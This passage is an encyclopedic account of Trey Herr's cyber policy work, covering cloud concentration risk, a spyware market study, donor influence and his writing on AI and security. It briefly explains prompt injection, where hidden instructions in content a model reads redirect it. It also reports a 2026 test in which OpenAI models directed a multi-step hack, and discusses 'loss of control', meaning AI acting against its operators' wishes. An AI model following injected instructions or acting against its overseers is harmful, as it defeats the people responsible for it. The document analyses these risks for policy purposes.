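Zuo and colleagues accept that the cloud may well be safer on average, since Amazon or Google can afford better security than a hospital can, and they do not want critical services to leave it. They worry about how far a failure can spread. A single flaw in a shared system can expose all its customers at once, whereas an attacker has to study a thousand separate data centers one at a time.

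Their evidence that this could cripple a critical sector is weaker. Most of the outages they describe lasted minutes or hours, and many of the best-known victims were consumer services. Much of what they report about how banks and exchanges use the cloud comes from customer stories the providers published as advertising. The US Treasury's 2023 findings support the claim better. Some financial institutions told the Treasury they had not known how many data centers they depended on until something went wrong.

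The proposed oversight would therefore begin with gathering information. In the United States, a federal agency is responsible for the security of each critical sector, such as the Treasury for finance. Each agency would set up a Cloud Management Office to survey which essential functions run in the cloud, with which providers, on what contract terms and with what fallback. It would then revise the sector's reporting rules to fill the gaps. Congress would also convene a task force to design a body, possibly within CISA, to address risks shared across sectors and collect information from the providers. Maia Hamin, a co-author, told The Record's *Power lines* that, in its policy, the government still assesses cloud products and neglects the infrastructure beneath them.

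The plan could run into trouble here because providers regard the design of their systems as a trade secret, and Zuo and colleagues suspect that some do not fully know it themselves. In 2021 the Commerce Department postponed the question of bills of materials for cloud services because the methods were not mature enough. A new regulator could have the legal power to demand a map of dependencies that the provider has never made. Herr's colleague Sara Ann Brackett extended this work to the infrastructure behind AI in Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, and in the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026).

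### Commercial spyware

In 2015 Herr and Rosenzweig left surveillance software off both export control lists they discussed. Herr returned to the subject in March 2021, when he co-wrote two reports on companies that sell governments access to other people's devices. The main study, *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), came out in September 2024 as a joint project of the Initiative and a research center at American University. It maps the market for spyware, meaning software that gives someone unauthorized remote access to a device to watch its user or copy data. The title refers to the vendors' habit of taking names from mythology.

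The team began with the best-known vendors, using reports by news outlets and by research and human rights groups such as Citizen Lab and Amnesty International. They looked up each company in government business registries and commercial databases to find its directors, subsidiaries, investors and, where possible, suppliers, and these names led to further companies. Court records and leaked files filled some gaps, including internal documents from Hacking Team, whose Galileo system Herr had written about in 2015. A vendor qualified if it advertised spyware, if journalists or researchers had described it as selling spyware, or if documents showed that it did. The team required at least two public sources for every entry. They excluded "stalkerware", which a spouse or partner typically installs, and tools that need physical access to a phone.

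The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* covers 435 entities in 42 countries from 1992 to 2023. Of these, 49 are spyware vendors, and the rest are 179 individuals, 95 investors, 36 subsidiaries, 32 holding companies, 24 partner firms and 20 suppliers. The report finds that the market is concentrated in Israel, Italy and India, that the same people start one vendor after another, and that companies often change their names or move to another jurisdiction. Much of the money comes from abroad. Vendors also partner with makers of surveillance hardware.

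Because of these habits, sanctions on a single company achieve little. The US government put NSO Group and Candiru on its export blacklist in 2021, but Candiru has also used the name Saito Tech, so anyone checking a supplier has to know both names. The recommendations are therefore meant to reveal owners, investors and suppliers and make it harder for vendors to escape rules by moving. This approach is more promising than controlling code at the border, which Herr had doubted in 2015, because a company needs registration papers and a bank account even when its product can cross a border undetected.

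The same reliance on paperwork limits the findings. The data omit vendors that never registered or that nobody has exposed, and some countries publish far more about companies than others. Roberts and colleagues say they can describe only their sample. Risky Business' *The Three I's In Spyware* notes that Israel accounts for nearly 44 percent of the entities and names eight vendors there. Those eight are about 16 percent of the 49 vendors, so much of Israel's share consists of people, investors and related firms. Some of that share may reflect how closely journalists have studied companies like NSO Group. The size of the market in dollars is also unknown. The team traced a popular estimate of $12 billion to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source for it.

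Three colleagues published a second edition without Herr in September 2025. According to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*, it covers 561 entities in 46 countries and lists 31 American investors, up from 11. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Surveying the Global Spyware Market* gives 12 American investors in the first edition and 20 new ones. The increase is large by either count, but it combines new investments with older ones found through another year of research.

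### Donors and independence

Some of the companies the Initiative studied also gave money to its parent program. According to a disclosure below Herr's early 2025 Atlantic Council article *What's missing from the AI debate?*, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft donated to the Technology Programs but had no part in the article. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held more than 65 percent of the cloud market when Zuo and colleagues wrote about it, and Herr had worked for Microsoft until 2019.

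When he took the job, Herr had praised think tanks as "independent of national or corporate equity". The Technology Programs' funding is not independent in this sense, but their research conclusions still can be, as the Council promises. *Breaking Trust* includes a notice that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that donors neither determine nor necessarily endorse it.

Several publications would have been unwelcome to these companies. The proposals in *Breaking Trust* would expose GitHub, which Microsoft owns, to lawsuits, and *Four myths about the cloud* criticizes providers for telling customers little about how they manage risk. The 2023 cloud report calls for the government to demand details that providers keep secret. Other positions suit the companies better. In *Four myths*, Herr also objects when governments, including democratic ones, require local or national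 clouds, because this undermines the shared infrastructure that makes the business profitable. The 2023 report stops short of proposing a full system of regulation. Exposing spyware vendors serves Google and Meta, because those vendors attack the phones and apps that the two companies make.

None of this shows that a donor changed a conclusion. Sponsors can also influence research indirectly, by choosing which subjects to fund, and a notice about authorship does not address that. The 2025 disclosure gives no amounts or dates. It also does not show who funded *Breaking Trust* or *Four myths*, because it covers the Technology Programs as a whole, and the Initiative was still part of the Scowcroft Center when it published them.

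### Teaching at American University

While running the Initiative, Herr was also an assistant professor of global security and policy at American University's School of International Service in Washington. His faculty page lists a practicum called "Cybersecurity Policy in Action" for spring 2024 and a course on cyber policy, conflict and international affairs for fall 2024. For spring 2026, after he had left the Initiative, the university lists "Cybersecurity and Policy", a course in its US foreign policy series.

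The Council has also worked with the university on the Washington round of the Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, in which student teams compete to advise on responding to a simulated cyber crisis. In Shahwan (2025), *Cyber policy in action*, competitors and judges from the 2025 round discuss the competition's value as training for the profession.

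## Writing on artificial intelligence and the end of the directorship, 2024 to 2026

Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, improved rapidly during Herr's last two years as director. His main publications on it are an August 2024 brief, written with two colleagues, on how AI could help attackers and defenders, and a February 2025 essay on how investors and officials misjudge progress in AI.

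### The 2024 brief

In *AI in cyber and software security*, Hamin, Lin and Herr (2024) list ways AI could help or harm security, without forecasting whether it will favor attackers or defenders overall. For each one, they name the "drivers", the factors that would increase the benefit or harm. Policymakers can then work out which of these factors they can change.

The brief covers four benefits: finding and fixing vulnerabilities, helping programmers write safer code, searching security data for signs of an attack, and automating neglected chores such as installing patches. How much AI helps with finding vulnerabilities depends partly on whether it catches flaws that fuzzers and other existing tools miss, how much it costs, and whether programmers know how to use it and can do so inside the software they already use. A tool that raises many false alarms helps less, because someone has to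 check each one.

Hamin and colleagues divide the risks by the AI user's intentions. In malicious misuse, someone uses AI to break into other people's systems. Well-meaning users can also be harmed, such as a programmer who accepts insecure code from an AI assistant. The two risks need different remedies, because a company can train its model to refuse criminals' requests, but that doesn't protect a programmer who asks an innocent question and gets a bad answer.

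Hackers were already using AI in 2024. OpenAI had reported disrupting state-linked groups that used its models to research targets, fix scripts and write phishing emails. Hamin and colleagues did not think this proved a great change, since search engines help hackers too. They picked out three developments that would help attackers much more:

- content for highly sophisticated social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, such as a deepfake that impersonates a known person
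- the discovery of new vulnerabilities, and the writing of exploits for them, at an above-human level
- AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, that can link the stages of an attack

The brief's best evidence of harm to well-meaning users is a Stanford experiment published in 2023. Researchers gave two groups of programmers the same problems and let only one group use an AI assistant. On an encryption task, 3 percent of the programmers with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 22 percent of those without it. Among the programmers with the assistant, those who trusted it less were more likely to write secure code. Hamin and colleagues accept that assistants had probably changed since then. The finding about trust may hold true for longer, because it concerns the programmers' habits.

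The danger grows when companies connect a model to their files and let it act. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the model may follow them. Hamin and colleagues expect a version of the "Peter Principle", the idea that organizations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. Companies may keep giving AI systems more authority until one fails.

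Policy would be simple if the benefits and the harms had different causes. According to the brief, three important drivers increase both, and only a few work mainly in one direction:

| Driver | Benefit to security | Risk to security |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at finding vulnerabilities | Developers can fix flaws before release | Attackers can find the same flaws |
| Trustworthiness | People can delegate work without checking all of it | The more they delegate, the more a failure costs |
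| Openness of models | Small organizations get cheap tools they can test and adapt | Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor them |
| Realistic impersonation | Very little | Fraud and social engineering |
| Education of users | Wider adoption and fewer mistakes | Very little |
| Better ways to measure trustworthiness | Users know where they can rely on a model | Very little |

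An AI model cannot reliably distinguish a security tester from a thief when both ask it to find flaws in a program. Herr and Rosenzweig faced the same difficulty with Metasploit in 2015. For vulnerability hunting and coding, Hamin and colleagues think the best available policy may be to help defenders adopt AI before attackers commonly use it. They think requiring labels on AI-generated media would bring easier gains, though they admit criminals will ignore such a law.

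They also suggest that AI companies bear more of the cost of making their systems safe to use. Leading models are so expensive to train that a few large companies build most of them, and those companies are under pressure to sell products regardless of their shortcomings. The brief compares this to the long debate over software liability, in which vendors profited from insecure products without paying for the consequences. The brief is less specific than *Breaking Trust*, which had put a dollar limit on the lawsuits it proposed. It does not say who could sue an AI company or for what.

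The method's main weakness is that it does not weigh the drivers against each other. The brief puts user education on the same kind of list as above-human hacking ability, so an official with a limited budget would not learn from it which to deal with first.

### How the brief has held up

The brief's assessment of AI models dates from mid-2024 and is now outdated. Hamin and colleagues cited the developers of a Meta benchmark, who found that no language model did very well on its challenges. They also cited Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities. The team got better results by giving models access to tools, but thought the models needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to researchers' daily work. Hamin and colleagues judged that the systems of the time probably could not defend a network without human direction.

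Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, made cybersecurity headlines in April 2026. Anthropic called it too powerful and dangerous to release to the public, according to a CBS News clip in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

Soon AI was also finding vulnerabilities in practice. According to the Atlantic Council's list of publications, Jen Roberts, who led the Initiative's spyware research, wrote in May that hackers had used AI to find a zero-day. In August, *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (Tews, 2026) pointed to incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI found and exploited vulnerabilities faster than companies could patch them.

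AI agents also advanced quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) summarized a discussion whose participants thought that AI could already plan, carry out and adapt actions in a cyber operation. It was still unreliable over longer tasks, but they warned that even short periods of autonomy might speed up attacks. By July, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, was describing a hack that OpenAI's models had carried out during a test of their abilities, directing each of its several steps. Agents that could link the stages of an attack had therefore appeared, at least in a test, within two years of the brief.

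Hamin and colleagues identified the right abilities to watch but did not predict how soon AI would gain them. They gave too little space to patching, which they listed among the "often neglected" tasks that AI might ease. If AI finds flaws faster than companies can fix them, finding more helps defenders only when companies patch them. AI would probably also raise the rate of rediscovery, which Herr had tried to measure at Harvard, because more people could easily find the same flaw.

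In a June 2026 article listed by the Atlantic Council, Sara Ann Brackett argued that the leading AI companies should contribute to securing open-source software, which new models were straining. Her proposal resembles the brief's idea of shifting costs to the makers.

The events of 2026 fit less well into the brief's division between malicious misuse and harm to well-meaning users. A post listed on the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* page argues that policymakers should think about Mythos in terms of loss of control instead of misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The OpenAI test shows why this matters, because the testers were not criminals and the problem went beyond someone relying on a bad answer. The brief comes closest to loss of control in its driver "untrustworthy outputs", which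 includes outputs that conflict with the operator's goals. Searches found no statement by Herr on misaligned AI or loss of control.

### The case for patience

In *What's missing from the AI debate? Patience*, which the Atlantic Council published on February 18, 2025, Herr turned from what AI can do to how people judge it. He calls AI a "systems problem" because a model's performance depends on the chips, the connections between them, the memory, the data, the training method and how a company deploys the model. An improvement in one part often moves the bottleneck to another. For example, faster chips sit idle if the network between them is slow, and larger models need more memory. How engineers divide a model among chips and data centers during training can matter more than the speed of the chips.

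More computing power therefore does not necessarily produce a better model. Herr objects to forecasting progress from one number. He does not deny that computing power helps, and he accepts that the field has largely agreed on the need for vast datasets and, in many cases, larger models. The Federation of American Scientists' participants later made a similar point, crediting recent gains not simply to larger models but to techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, so those gains do not show that companies could have bought much less of it.

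Herr uses the chip company Nvidia to show how slowly an advantage can build. He traces its success in the 2020s to the 2007 launch of CUDA, software for programming Nvidia's chips, and to the 2019 deal for Mellanox, whose technology connects computers in data centers. Many people saw that success as sudden, and for years many had thought of Nvidia as a supplier to gamers and Bitcoin enthusiasts.

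He then argues that AI is in a bubble that is financial, intellectual and political. About half of all new venture capital in 2024 went into AI companies, and more than 60 percent in the last quarter. Herr thinks firms were investing on a scale "detached from clear paths to profitability". Investors, company leaders and commentators had reasons to keep predicting success, and each group's confidence encouraged the others. He adds that the technology is real despite the bubble.

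His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had caused alarm in January 2025. DeepSeek said the model could compete with top American ones at a small fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent, according to The Cipher Brief's *China’s DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*. Herr complains that journalists misread DeepSeek's paper and then repeated one another's mistakes. He does not name an article or explain the misreading, so readers cannot check the charge. Less than three weeks earlier, the Council had itself published an alarmed column, *DeepSeek poses a Manhattan Project–sized challenge for Trump*.

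Finally, Herr criticizes the "arms race" metaphor because it depends on competitors sharing an understanding of how they would use the arms. He notes that such understandings are fragile even for much older technologies. AI is also a mix of commercial products, free software, infrastructure and research, so different countries and companies want different things from it. He sees no agreed finish line, and little lasting advantage in reaching an imaginary one first.

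The Trump administration moved in the opposite direction in July 2025, when it published an AI Action Plan with more than 100 recommendations for achieving global dominance, as described in CSIS's *Experts React* (2025). Others shared Herr's doubts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the story of a race with China misrepresents China's priorities and has crowded out useful policy. Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* keeps the word "race" but drops the idea of a single superweapon, describing a contest over how societies think, work and make decisions. Part of Herr's objection does not apply to this version, because it does not depend on the race having a finish line.

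A more serious objection is that AI improved very quickly after he wrote, and waiting has risks. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025), reporting on a congressional hearing in December 2025, warned that if Congress acted too slowly, it might as well not act. In March 2026, CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reported no sign that progress was slowing. An official who dismissed AI hacking as hype when the essay appeared would have had about fourteen months before Anthropic decided that Mythos was too capable for general release.

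Herr's argument still partly holds. He asks for patience in interpreting events, and an official can be slow to draw conclusions from one new model and still prepare early for better ones. But his essay offers no way to recognize a lasting advance while it is happening. He also writes a lot about false urgency and very little about the danger of acting late, which is greater in security when attackers can use a new ability at once.

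The essay also does not ask companies to develop AI more slowly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), others proposed that in July 2026, calling for an international agreement to spread the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, over many years.

Herr's claim about finance has to be judged separately from his claim about technology, because share prices can fall on news of technical progress. Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025 because a competitor seemed to have built a good model cheaply.

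The essay gives no date or size for a crash, so almost any later fall in share prices would seem to confirm its warning. Herr had criticized people for treating rising investment as proof of technical progress, and treating falling prices as proof that progress had stopped would be the same mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes three outlooks on AI that affect how people see cyber risk. Some people think AI is in a hype cycle and the fears are overrated. Others think it is a normal technology whose dangers defenders can manage over a couple of decades. A third group expects superintelligence and attacks beyond human control. Herr's talk of a bubble resembles the hype view, but the 2024 brief took the risks seriously and relied on defenders adopting new tools, which is closer to the normal-technology view.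 Events moved quickly in 2026, which is a problem for that view if defenders need decades to manage the dangers.

In *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, published in April, Zuber and Herr (2026) say that generative AI is still in its "commercial infancy" and that using it well takes time and tolerance for failure. But they urge NATO to finish moving to the cloud by 2029 instead of 2030, with the core systems working by 2027. NATO's 32 members collect plenty of intelligence but share it slowly and selectively. Zuber and Herr propose shared cloud systems in which each country keeps control of its own data, and common technical standards that all new cloud services must meet by 2029.

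The two positions are compatible, because an organization can build the infrastructure before it knows which AI tools will be worth running on it. But Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud services to NATO, supported the brief. The brief also advises NATO not to start from a server's location when judging risk, and to rely more on technical checks such as control of encryption keys. This advice has good security reasons behind it, but it also suits an American provider. The Council says it kept control of the content.

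### Leaving the Initiative

Herr was no longer director by the time the NATO brief appeared. The Atlantic Council still called him senior director on its website on November 7, 2025, but called him a former senior director by January 2, 2026. Tech Policy Press, an outside publication, still gave his old title on December 11, 2025. He probably left the post around the end of 2025, but the exact date is uncertain because websites often keep old biographies.

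Searches have found no announcement of his departure, no reason for it and no named successor. According to DFRLab's page on Tess deBlanc-Knowles, she oversees the Initiative as senior director of all the Council's Technology Programs, but the page does not describe her as Herr's replacement.

American University still listed Herr as an assistant professor in May 2026, with a course that spring. In November 2026 the Atlantic Council, where he remains a nonresident senior fellow, described him as "a former senior director of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative and assistant professor" at American University. "Former" could apply to both posts or only to the first, so it is unclear whether he kept the professorship after May. No other new post has been found.
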